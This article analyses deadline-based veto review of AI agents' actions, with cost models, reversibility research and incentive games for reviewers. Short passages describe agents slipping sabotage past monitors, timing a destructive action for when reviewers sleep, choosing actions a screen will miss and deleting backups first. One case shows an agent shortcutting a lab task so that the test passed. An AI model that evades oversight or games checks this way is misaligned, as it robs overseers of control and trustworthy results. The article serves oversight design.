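# Accept-unless-challenged review of AI agents' actions: when it is safe

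## What accept-unless-challenged review is

Accept-unless-challenged review is a rule under which an action stands unless someone entitled to object does so within a set time. Diplomats use a version called a silence procedure. A chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed if no delegation objects by then. The same rule can govern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking their own steps in other software, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The time for objections starts when the agent acts or announces that it is about to act, and silence until the deadline counts as consent.

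When an action goes unchallenged, the record doesn't show whether somebody checked it and found it harmless or nobody looked at it.

A hypothetical company's coding agents carry out 10,000 actions a day. Most are small, like opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. Some have wider effects, such as installing a package from the internet or changing who may read a database, and occasionally an agent deletes a cloud server. The figure of 10,000 comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which gives an illustrative snapshot of that many actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, the closed-off area where the agent may work freely, and 720 needed permission to go beyond it. The snapshot doesn't specify a time period, so the daily rate is an assumption.

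One person approving all 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have under three seconds for each. If only the 720 boundary-crossing actions needed approval, that person would have 40 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work. That is enough time to read a command, but far too little to find out whether a server still holds data that somebody needs.

That arithmetic makes the question pressing in late 2026. Agents now run for long stretches and in groups, and people who must approve every step find ways around it. Trębacz and colleagues describe three. Some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Others write standing permissions that are far too broad; a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". The rest keep clicking "approve" without fully understanding what they approve, whether from fatigue or lack of expertise. OpenAI responded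 by having a second AI agent judge each boundary-crossing request before it runs, and this agent approved about 99% of them. Every such action still has to wait for approval. Under accept-unless-challenged review, an action is instead accepted when no answer comes.

### Prior approval and after-the-fact audit

Prior approval is the opposite rule, under which the agent can't act until a reviewer says yes. If the reviewer is inattentive, the agent has to wait, and people notice the delay and complain. Under accept-unless-challenged review, the agent's actions go through anyway, so the reviewer's inattention has no visible effect until one of those actions turns out to be harmful.

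Prior approval and accept-unless-challenged review can both set a deadline for a human response, but they differ in what happens if nobody answers in time. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design for a kernel, a layer of software through which all of an agent's actions must pass. The kernel can hold an action for a human response and put a time limit on the hold. If the limit expires without an answer, the kernel rejects the action, so this is prior approval with a time limit. If the kernel accepted the action instead, the same design would implement accept-unless-challenged review.

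After-the-fact audit means reading the record once the work is over, usually with no deadline and no standing power to undo anything. It can find problems that a quick look would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports a case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent was supposed to compare the speeds of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within the allowed tolerance and the test marked the answer correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

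This kind of reading is slow. Passi and Singh also cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read. A person who wants to object before a deadline may have to read a log that long first.

| Rule | When the action takes effect | What an objection does | If nobody looks |
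|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After a reviewer says yes | Blocks it | It never happens |
| Accept-unless-challenged, held execution | When the window closes | Cancels it before it happens | It happens, late |
| Accept-unless-challenged, execute-first | At once | Triggers its reversal | It stands |
| After-the-fact audit | At once | May start a repair | It stands |

### Held execution and execute-first

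The two middle rows of the table are variants of the same rule, and for some actions the difference between them can determine whether the review is safe. Both have a challenge window, the time in which an objection can still stop or undo the action. In held execution, the action waits until the window closes. In execute-first, the action runs at once and an objection triggers its reversal.

Suppose an agent decides at ten in the morning to delete a server, and the review window is four hours. Under held execution, the server stays up until two, and an engineer who objects at one o'clock prevents the deletion. Under execute-first, the server is deleted at ten. An objection at five past ten can only start a restoration, which works if a recent backup exists and the affected customers can tolerate the outage. The order hardly matters for an edit to a source file, since version control keeps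 the old text and anyone can restore it. An email to a customer can't be unsent, so an objection under execute-first can lead to an apology at most.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the single most important criterion for deciding how much an agent may do alone, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Under the article's software security framework, an agent may cut a live server off from the network without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. The testing condition is easy to skip and probably matters most, since a company that has never restored a server from its backups does not know whether its deletions are reversible.

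Many actions are only partly reversible. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the example of a rollback that restores a code repository but doesn't remove a public message the agent sent. A company that sorts its agents' actions into "reversible" and "irreversible" by command name will get some of them wrong.

Holding every action is no solution either, because work that depends on a held action has to wait or go ahead on the guess that nobody will object. The situation can also change during the hold. For example, the server may gain a new user between ten and two o'clock. *Right to History* deals with a similar problem for actions that need a person's approval. When a person approves a held action, the kernel runs its checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. A held action that proceeds on silence needs that second check at least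 as much, because no person has looked at it.

Execute-first has the reverse problem, because the agents keep working after a mistake and some of their later actions will build on it. If the company's agents run around the clock, they take about 400 more actions for every hour that passes before someone objects.

### The parts of the scheme

Every version of the scheme has a proposer, whose action or claim is under review, and challengers, who are entitled to object within the window. In the example, the proposer is a coding agent, and the challengers might be the company's on-call engineers, the team that owns the server, a second AI model, or all of them. A challenger whose assigned job is to check is usually called a reviewer.

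Who has the right to challenge an action matters because the people it harms are often not the people who set the agent to work. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice of the action, no way to identify it and no route to a correction. A person in that position cannot make use of the challenge window.

The window can be too short for a proper review. Ghanem proposes comparing it with the time a competent person needs for the review. If the window is shorter, people can't approve actions one by one, and the remaining options are to let the agent act within limits fixed in advance or not to automate the action. The same comparison applies to a right of veto, since a reviewer with ten minutes to object to a change that takes thirty minutes to understand can't assess it in time.

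An arbiter, either a person or a system, must then decide whether an objection is right. A company can do without a separate arbiter by letting any objection stop the action, which is simple and works well as long as objections are few and sincere. Finally, the company needs a way to stop or reverse actions. A cancel button can stop those held in the queue, and a revert or a backup can undo those that have already run.

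Public descriptions of agent systems rarely explain how to recover from a wrong action or contest one. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use their tools and 37 what traces agents leave for monitoring, but only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action and only 1 a way to contest one. Some builders may have controls that they don't describe publicly. But the sample favoured documents with plenty of detail about how the systems run, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a choice of vague documents.

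How many harmful actions challengers catch depends on two numbers. Coverage is the share of actions that anyone, human or AI, looks at within the window. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reviewers object to, out of those they look at. If the company's reviewers look at 500 of the 10,000 actions, chosen at random, and object to 80% of the harmful ones they see, they catch about 4% of all harmful actions (5% times 80%). They would catch more by looking at the riskiest actions first, provided they can tell which those are.

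Coverage is easy to log, but the catch rate is much harder to know because nobody counts the harmful actions that reviewers miss. One remedy is to add planted errors, which are known bad items, to the stream and test whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors may also give reviewers a reason to check. When real errors are rare, reviewers gain too little from checking, so nobody does it, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

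### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

The idea of giving a person limited time to stop a machine is much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms remotely. Because full autonomy was out of reach for this work, they described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human.

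Most later writers reproduce the list in a condensed form, and three consecutive levels in it match the rules above quite closely. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is prior approval. At level 6, it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is held execution. At level 7, it acts and then must inform the human, which is close to execute-first but includes no way to undo the action.

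The wording of level 6 has weakened since 1978. In the original, the computer picks an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", which is a requirement that a design can fail to meet. The condensed list, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) traces to a 2000 article by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, gives the human a restricted time, whose length the designer chooses. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* also observes that the original phrase implies a person who is watching the computer work and has some way to stop it, yet the model includes no stop function. The 1978 table covered "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision by one machine with one person attending to it, which is far from ten thousand steps a day.

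Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the single scale because automation and human control are separate, and a design can have a lot of both. An engineer with four hours and a working cancel button surely has more control over a deletion than one who must approve something every three seconds, yet the ten-level list always ranks a veto as one step less human control than an approval.

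### Four practices that resemble it

Few AI agents run under a formal challenge window, so much of the evidence about the rule comes from elsewhere, mostly from four practices.

An optimistic rollup processes blockchain transactions away from the main chain, mainly to save money, and then posts the claimed result to the main chain. The result stands unless a challenger proves it wrong within a set period, often about a week. Each side usually deposits a bond, which is money it loses if its claim or objection turns out to be wrong. The arbiter is a program that can rerun the disputed step of the computation, but rerunning a computation can't settle a question such as whether anyone still needed a server.

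In some software projects, a trusted developer merges a change into the shared code before colleagues review it. If they find a fault, they use version control to revert the change. This execute-first practice is the closest match to the coding agents in the example, though developers have reputations to lose and work far more slowly than the agents.

On Wikipedia, most edits appear at once. Volunteers called patrollers, helped by automated tools, look through recent changes and undo the bad ones. There is no formal deadline, since an editor can revert a change years later, but the practical time limit is how long the edit stays where somebody is likely to see it.

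AI control is a line of AI safety research on oversight that should hold even if the agent works against its overseers. In a typical experiment, one team has a model try to slip sabotage past another team's monitors, and the researchers count how often it succeeds. Unlike ordinary coding mistakes, sabotage can be timed to avoid reviewers. An agent that knows when the on-call engineer goes to bed could file its deletion just afterward and let the four hours allowed for a challenge run out.

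## A cost model of default acceptance and prior approval

Prior approval takes more of reviewers' time, while accept-unless-challenged review may allow more harm. A simple model expresses both as costs in dollars per action, so a company can compare the two rules for each kind of action its agents take.

### The expected cost of an action

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and H the loss if a harmful action takes full effect. A check costs c, and waiting for the check or for the window to close costs D. Both c and D can differ between the two rules. Under prior approval, the reviewer catches a share q of the harmful actions. Under accept-unless-challenged review, the reviewer objects in time to a share a of them. The value of a depends on coverage, the catch rate and whether the reviewer finishes before the deadline, so a longer window tends to raise it. A reversal recovers a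 share r of the loss.

| Rule | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | c + D + p(1 − q)H |
| Held execution | c + D + p(1 − a)H |
| Execute-first | c + p(1 − ar)H |

The last term in each row is the average loss that remains after review. A timely objection prevents the whole loss in held execution but recovers only the share r in execute-first, so a and r are multiplied together there.

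### A worked example

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and ignore delay for now. A hasty approval costs $2 and catches 14% of harmful actions, roughly the 13.6% found in an experiment on human reviewers. A careful approval costs $20 and catches 95%. Under the other two rules, an AI model screens every action for $0.05, which leads to a timely objection to 80% of harmful actions. Apart from the 14%, these figures are assumptions.

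Held execution lets through 20% of the harmful actions, or 1 in every 5,000 actions overall. If each one loses $1 million, the average loss is $200 per action, and the screen adds five cents. The same calculation gives the other costs.

| Rule | $100 loss | $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.10 | $1,000.00 |
| Hasty approval | $2.09 | $862.00 |
| Careful approval | $20.01 | $70.00 |
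| Held execution | $0.07 | $200.05 |
| Execute-first, all recovered | $0.07 | $200.05 |
| Execute-first, half recovered | $0.11 | $600.05 |
| Execute-first, nothing recovered | $0.15 | $1,000.05 |

For the $100 loss, careful approval costs nearly 300 times as much as held execution. A company with 10,000 such actions a day would spend $200,000 a day on reviewers to prevent losses that would average $1,000 a day without review. For the $1 million loss, careful approval is by far the cheapest rule. Hasty approval is more expensive than held execution at every size of loss because it costs more than the screen and catches less.

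Careful approval and held execution cost the same when 20 + 0.00005H = 0.05 + 0.0002H, which gives H = $133,000. Above that loss, careful approval is cheaper. In general, the crossing point is the difference in checking costs divided by p(q − a), so it depends heavily on the gap between the two catch rates. If the screen led to timely objections in 90% of harmful cases instead of 80%, the crossing point would rise to $399,000. If it matched the careful reviewer's 95%, careful approval would cost more at any size of loss.

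Execute-first fails when nothing can be recovered (r = 0). Even when an objection arrives, the company bears the whole loss and has also paid for the screen, so execute-first costs five cents more than no review. Careful approval becomes cheaper than execute-first at a loss of only $21,000.

The choice between the two accept-unless-challenged rules depends on the cost of delay. Holding an action reduces the average loss by pa(1 − r)H, so it is worth doing only if the wait costs less than that. If the loss would be unrecoverable, a hold is worth up to $800 per action for a $1 million loss, but only eight cents for a $100 loss. A company that holds actions for four hours to prevent $100 losses is probably wasting money.

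The formulas also leave out false alarms. Suppose the screen also objects to 1% of harmless actions. The company would then face about 108 objections a day, only eight of them correct. Having a person settle each one for $20 would add about $0.22 to the cost per action. Held execution would still be far cheaper than approval when losses are small, and the crossing point would barely move, to about $132,000.

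### What makes an action reversible

For coding agents, r is often zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among those that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair, 29% needed substantial effort and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

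*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a server therefore can't be exactly undone, even with a complete backup, if customers ran into the outage.

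They also rated 536 tools that agents can call, such as commands to edit a file or post a message. Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, 115 are irreversible and only 31 are exactly restorable, according to the draft ratings. Those ratings may be too favourable, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 67 of the 148 new ratings were less favourable than the draft and only 6 were more favourable. These counts don't give the share of agents' actions that a company could reverse, since agents use some tools far more than others.

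The usual way to record an earlier state is a snapshot, a copy taken before the action. The snapshot must be kept until the challenge window closes. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each risky command, restores it if the command ends in an error, and otherwise discards it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the command runs without error, the system discards the snapshot before anyone can object.

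A company can't take a snapshot of an airline's booking system to undo an agent's booking, but it can cancel the booking. Cancelling is a compensating action, an idea from 1980s database research that split long transactions into short steps, each with a compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its system logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that offsets it. After a failure it can't get around, the system works backwards through the log, undoing each action before the earlier ones it relied on. If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This assumption is dangerous because the tools without a compensating action include those whose effects are permanent.

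Reversal also gets harder once other work builds on the mistake. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, another edit followed, and the researchers tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring the old file erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one if they were in separate paragraphs. If both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

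The result was worse with Git, the version-control program that many software teams use. The undo command removed the most recent commit, or saved set of changes. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. Under execute-first, a longer window gives reviewers more time to object, which raises a, but it also gives others more time to build on the mistake, which lowers r.

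One remedy is to track which steps rely on which. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that records what an agent read as well as what it changed, and groups the steps that must be kept or undone together.

### GoEX and its successors

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, were the first to describe undo and damage confinement for agents built on language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the command beforehand, so an agent should act first as long as the user can undo the action or knows that the damage is limited. They accept that some work, such as an audit report, may also need a check of the process.

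If they are right, reviewers will catch more under execute-first than the worked example assumes. Suppose seeing the result raises timely objections from 80% to 95%, and reversal recovers 90% of the loss. Execute-first then saves 85.5% of the potential loss, compared with 80% for held execution.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In reversal, the language model writes a second command to undo the first, and the system can test the pair on a small mock database or a copy of the files. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the undo command may be wrong. Versioning is more reliable but slower. The system keeps a database transaction open, or uses Git for files, until the user accepts the changes or rolls them back.

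Neither works for an email that has already been sent, so GoEX falls back on damage confinement, which means limiting in advance what the agent can do. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEX implemented this crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request to decide which passwords and keys the agent could use.

In the cost model, damage confinement lowers H. Suppose a company caps what an agent can lose in one action at $100,000 instead of $1 million. The cost of held execution falls from $200.05 to $20.05 per action, while careful approval now costs $25. The cap moves the action below the crossing point and also limits the damage from harmful actions that nobody challenges.

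Patil and colleagues did not measure how often their undo worked. Later studies of similar systems mostly count repaired tasks, which gives only a rough idea of r. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that repair faults in emulated cloud services. The system refuses destructive commands or makes them recoverable, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It runs at most 20 commands at a time and undoes them if they leave the service less healthy. The agents solved 9 of 13 problems when they could undo a failed attempt and retry, 3 when they retried without undoing, and 2 when they had only one try. Automatic health checks trigger the undo in place of a human challenge, so the method depends on harm that the checks can detect. They might miss the deletion of an old archive that no running service uses.

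An agent's memory of a mistake can cause trouble too. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both the files and the agent's context, the record of earlier steps from which it works. Starting from 50 failed runs, agents that could rewind completed the task in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for agents that had to continue from where they were. On the main benchmark, the full system succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% when it restored only the files and 43.9% when it restored only the context. After a successful objection, a company should therefore probably clear the rejected step from the agent's context as well as repair the files. The system can't undo anything outside the agent's working folder, such as a request to another company's server.

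Other systems hold the changes back. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) let an agent work on a shadow copy of its files and held its outgoing messages in an outbox. They staged five failures and rolled each one back, typically in about four milliseconds, and work resumed correctly in all 15 checks. Once a message has left the outbox, the system can only log it or try to compensate for it. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem also keeps changes apart from the real files and shows the agent what each command did. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

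This arrangement lets a reviewer see the result before it takes effect, which gives held execution much of the advantage that GoEX claims for acting first. But the filesystem waits for the user to accept the changes, so it is a form of prior approval for a whole batch of work. The *UX Proposal* from GitLab, a software-hosting company, describes a long-term concept that would likewise hold an agent's comments, new issues and file edits until the user approves them. The proposal warns that rejecting one change may invalidate others that rely on it.

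An objection can also arrive while an action is running. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *UndoBench* by injecting faults into agents' work. When a fault left a change half finished, retrying never worked in any of the four workflows they tested. Checking the state before retrying worked in about a quarter of the runs, and all of the successes were in one workflow. In their main experiment, the server completed a change but its confirmation got lost. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle, often because they repeated a change that had already gone through. A reversal can fail in the same way. If the confirmation of a refund gets lost, the agent may pay the customer twice.

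### Where the model fails

The model does not account for correlated errors. Suppose a company adds the AI screen to careful approval for actions with a possible loss of $1 million. If the screen catches 80% of what the reviewer misses, the cost falls from $70 to about $30 per action. If the screen and the reviewer miss the same actions, the screen adds five cents per action and prevents no additional losses. Errors can also repeat across actions. A screen that catches 80% of harmful actions on average may catch every instance of four kinds of mistake and miss every instance of a fifth. If a new version of the agent starts making the fifth kind, all of those mistakes will get through.

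The chance of harm is also hard to know. If a company checks 10,000 actions thoroughly and finds no harm, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the crossing point in the example is about $443,000, and it rises as the rate falls. This estimate assumes that the company would have noticed any harm. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that made clear what the user knew, about 10% of users noticed the damage only later and 8% remained unaware of it.

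Expected cost is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million, so under the model careful approval is the best choice in both cases, at $70 per action. But at 10,000 actions a day, careful approval would still let through a billion-dollar loss about once every five and a half years, and held execution about once every 16 months. A company worth $100 million would not survive the first one. If it counts only what it can lose itself, it will set H far too low, and others will bear the rest of the damage. For such actions, a firm limit on the damage matters more than the choice between the rules.

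Finally, the catch rates in the model are averages over ordinary mistakes. An agent that wants to cause harm can choose when and how to act. If it takes only actions it can predict the screen will miss, a falls to zero, and the cost of held execution equals the cost of no review plus the cost of the screen. Careful approval has the same weakness if the agent can predict what the reviewer will overlook. The agent can also manipulate r, for example by deleting the backups before it deletes the server. Zhong and colleagues note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can erase. In their filesystem, only the user can make the agent's changes permanent.

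## Models of why anyone would check

The worked example assumed that a reviewer or an AI screen looks at every action. A person will look only if it is worth the effort, and it usually isn't when errors are rare. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, and work on it is most advanced for blockchain rollups, which are safe only if at least one person checks each claimed result before the challenge window closes.

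### The checking game

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model the dilemma as a game between two players. A proposer posts the result of a computation, which is either true or false. A checker then decides whether to rerun the computation, and a rerun always exposes a false claim. Four sums of money matter:

- C is the cost of a check.
- R is the proposer's bond, which goes to the checker if the checker exposes a false claim.
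- L is what the checker loses if a false claim gets through.
- U is what the proposer gains if a false claim gets through.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker R − C, proposer −R | Checker −C, proposer 0 |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker −L, proposer U | Both 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the checker always checks, the proposer has no reason to cheat. But checking a proposer who never cheats wastes money, so the checker stops, and the proposer then gains by cheating. In the only equilibrium, the proposer cheats at random and the checker checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

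The proposer's rate follows from the checker's payoffs. Suppose a share π of claims are false. A checker who checks earns πR − C on average, and one who doesn't loses πL. The two are equal when π(R + L) = C, so the false-claim rate is

π = C / (R + L).

The checker's rate follows from the proposer's payoffs. If the checker looks at a share α of claims, a false claim earns the proposer (1 − α)U − αR on average, while a true claim earns nothing. The two are equal when

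α = U / (R + U).

A false claim gets through when the proposer cheats and the checker doesn't look. The failure rate is therefore π(1 − α), or CR / ((R + L)(R + U)).

Mamageishvili and Felten, who work at Offchain Labs, the company behind the rollup Arbitrum, give an example in which checking a claim costs $1, the bond is $1 million, the checker can lose a $100,000 deposit and $1 billion can be stolen. The proposer then makes a false claim once in 1.1 million claims and the checker skips one claim in 1,001, so a false claim gets through about once in 1.1 billion. Since each failure costs $1 billion, the average loss is about 91 cents per claim, nearly the cost of checking it. They expect real rollups to be safer because some checkers also care about their reputation or the common good.

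### Why larger bonds and more checkers can backfire

The obvious way to improve on these figures is to raise the bond. But a larger bond discourages false claims, which leaves the checker with less to find, so the checker looks less often. The formulas give these rates for the same example:

| Bond | False claims | Claims the checker skips | False claims that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1.10 billion |
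| $10 million | 1 in 10.1 million | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1.02 billion |
| $100 million | 1 in 100.1 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1.10 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1.0 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2.00 billion |

As the bond grows, failures become slightly more common until it reaches √(UL), which is $10 million here. A $100 million bond is no safer than a $1 million one. Raising the checker's possible loss, L, avoids this problem. If L rises from $100,000 to $1 million, false claims fall by almost half, the checking rate stays the same, and a false claim gets through only once in 2 billion.

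Adding checkers makes matters worse. Each one checks less often, because another may also find the error and take a share of the reward. The chance that nobody checks stays at 1 in 1,001 however many checkers there are, since cheating stops being profitable at that point. But because each checker expects a smaller reward, false claims must be more common before checking is worth the cost.

The paper's text and table give different sizes for this effect, so these figures are calculated from its formulas, assuming no fine for a checker who misses an error that someone else catches. With 12 checkers, each checks 44% of claims. The proposer cheats once in 190,000 claims, nearly six times as often as with one checker, and a false claim gets through about once in 190 million claims. Together, the 12 checkers spend more than five times as much as one would.

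The argument for having several checkers is that some may go offline. If two of the 12 drop out unnoticed, the failure rate rises to about 1 in 60 million. If a lone checker drops out, every false claim gets through, so the failure rate is 1 in 1.1 million even if the proposer doesn't notice.

Volunteers may not help either. Mamageishvili and Felten add a bystander who has no deposit but may challenge a false claim that the regular checker has missed. The regular checker misses so few false claims that the bystander's expected reward is less than the cost of a check, so the bystander never checks. The same could happen at a company that lets its whole engineering department object to an agent's actions, if everyone knows that one colleague is assigned to check them.

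*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) adds the option of objecting without checking. A challenger loses a deposit if the objection is wrong and receives half of the proposer's bond if it is right. Landis concludes that the incentives don't produce the intended result, in which the proposer is honest and the challenger always checks.

In Landis's example, the two deposits are equal, a check costs 1/24 of a deposit, and successful cheating earns 24 deposits. The paper's solution, in which the proposer cheats about 30% of the time, isn't an equilibrium because the challenger would then do better to check every claim. In the corrected solution, the proposer cheats on one claim in 12, and the challenger checks 24 claims out of 25 and never objects without checking. One claim in 300 is then both false and unchallenged. This rate is so high because a check costs a twelfth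 of the reward for finding an error, compared with a millionth in the other example. Review of AI agents is probably closer to Landis's ratio, since an engineer needs several minutes to understand a server deletion and few employers would pay $1 million for stopping one.

### Bounties, penalties and attention tests

Bounties, which are rewards for finding errors, change what people work on. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's payments to outsiders who report security bugs. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by about 200%. Over the next six months it received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%. The evidence that the money caused the overall rise is weak, but high-value bugs clearly became more common. Veterans turned to more valuable targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined.

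Those bug hunters could expect to find something, but when errors are rare, a bounty gives people little reason to look. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, sums up Felten's view: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which the proposer is always honest and the checkers always do their work. When the proposer is always honest, the right report is always "success", so a checker can send it without looking.

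A penalty for silence, the L in the checking game, has the same weakness, because nobody pays it until a false claim gets through. Tas, Adler and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Accountable Safety for Rollups* that a rollup has to reward checking or punish inaction whether or not there was an error to find. Having the main chain recheck a random sample of claims would save little, because with Landis's numbers it would have to recheck more than 96% of them to deter cheating.

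Mamageishvili and Felten propose requiring checkers to give responses at random times, which only someone who did the work can do correctly. The proposer first publishes a puzzle and withholds the result of the computation. Each checker feeds the puzzle, a private key and the result into a formula, and the output determines whether that checker must respond. The proposer can work out the same output and report anyone who got it wrong. Checkers who skipped the computation don't know whether they have to respond, and they can't copy another checker because each has a different key.

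Suppose a checker must respond with probability P, and a response costs c to post and earns a payment w. A checker who does the work gets P(w − c) − C on average, and one who doesn't loses PL. Doing the work is better if

P > C / (w − c + L).

If a check costs $1, the deposit is $100,000 and the payment just covers the cost of posting, every checker will check every claim as long as responses come even slightly more often than once in 100,000 claims. But to attract checkers, the payments must also cover the cost of checking and the interest checkers give up on their deposits.

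*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) sets out a detailed design called the Randomized Attention Test. The proposer regularly posts a short fingerprint of the rollup's accounts. Occasionally, a program on the main chain picks one checker at random, who has until a deadline to supply the two numbers that combine to give the fingerprint. Checking is worthwhile if it costs no more per period than the fine for failing a test times the chance of a test, divided by the number of checkers.

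Lee assumes a cost of $600 a month, or 13.9 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a $498 fine, testing one checker in 0.28% of periods is enough, so each checker faces a test about every 25 days. The paper's figure of 74.7 days would fit a cost of $200 a month. Passing a test proves that the checker has kept up with the accounts but, as Lee acknowledges, not that the checker could complete a challenge. The chosen checker also knows about the test, so the deadline must be too short for a lazy checker to catch up.

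Planting errors is another way to give checkers a reason to check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, if the system's designer posts false claims at a rate above C/(R + L), about one in a million in their example, the checker always checks. Tas and colleagues describe TrueBit, a system that forces occasional wrong results for this purpose. Landis sees two practical problems. Checkers may watch only the parties who plant errors, and somebody has to pay when they find one.

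Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, calculate that planting a single bug gives the full benefit, and that the bug should be as easy to find as possible. Planting helps most when the budget for rewards is small. But in their model people choose only whether to search, and anyone who searches might also find the real bugs. A reviewer who can stop early would probably learn to look only for easy planted bugs.

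### When the proposer is an AI agent

The checking game assumes a proposer who cheats for money and could lose a bond. An AI agent that deletes the wrong server by accident isn't weighing the gain against the bond. A bond from the agent's maker may lead to a more careful agent next year, but it doesn't change the error rate of the agent now in use. In the game, when checking falls, cheating rises until checking is profitable again. Accidents don't become more frequent when nobody checks, so checking can stop and never resume.

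Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a check costs $5, which is five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. For the check to be worthwhile, the checker needs $50,000 at stake on each error, as a bounty for finding it, a penalty for missing it or a mix of the two. If checks catch only 80% of errors, the required stake rises to $62,500. The required stake doubles each time the agent's error rate halves.

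The company faces the same threshold, since a $5 check is worth making only if a harmful action would cost more than $50,000. But the company, not the reviewer, bears the loss. A team that would lose $1 million if its server disappeared faces an expected loss of $100 each time an agent decides to delete it. That team has reason to spend $5 on a check without a bounty, provided somebody tells it about the deletion in time. This is a strong reason to notify the people an action could hurt as well as the assigned reviewer.

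Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the general problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their finding that a company may reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers engaged. An AI with predictable weak spots is a better option. If reviewers knew which tenth of the actions contained nine-tenths of the errors, the stake needed for those actions would fall from $50,000 to about $5,600.

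Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that paying reviewers for accuracy is especially wasteful. If the company pays a bonus for every action that turns out right, and a check raises the chance of that by only 1 in 10,000, the bonus would have to be $50,000 to make checking worthwhile. The reviewer would collect it on nearly every action, checked or not. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated formulas may need less, but the pay still grows without limit as errors get rarer. The result extends to pay based on agreement between reviewers. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes comparing independent reports this way for blockchains, but two reviewers who approve everything will always agree.

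A bounty for successful objections avoids that waste, because the company pays only when the reviewer has stopped a harmful action. The bounty costs the company $5 per checked action on average. But few people would work on these terms, because a reviewer who checks 100 actions a day would wait 100 working days, on average, for each $50,000 payment.

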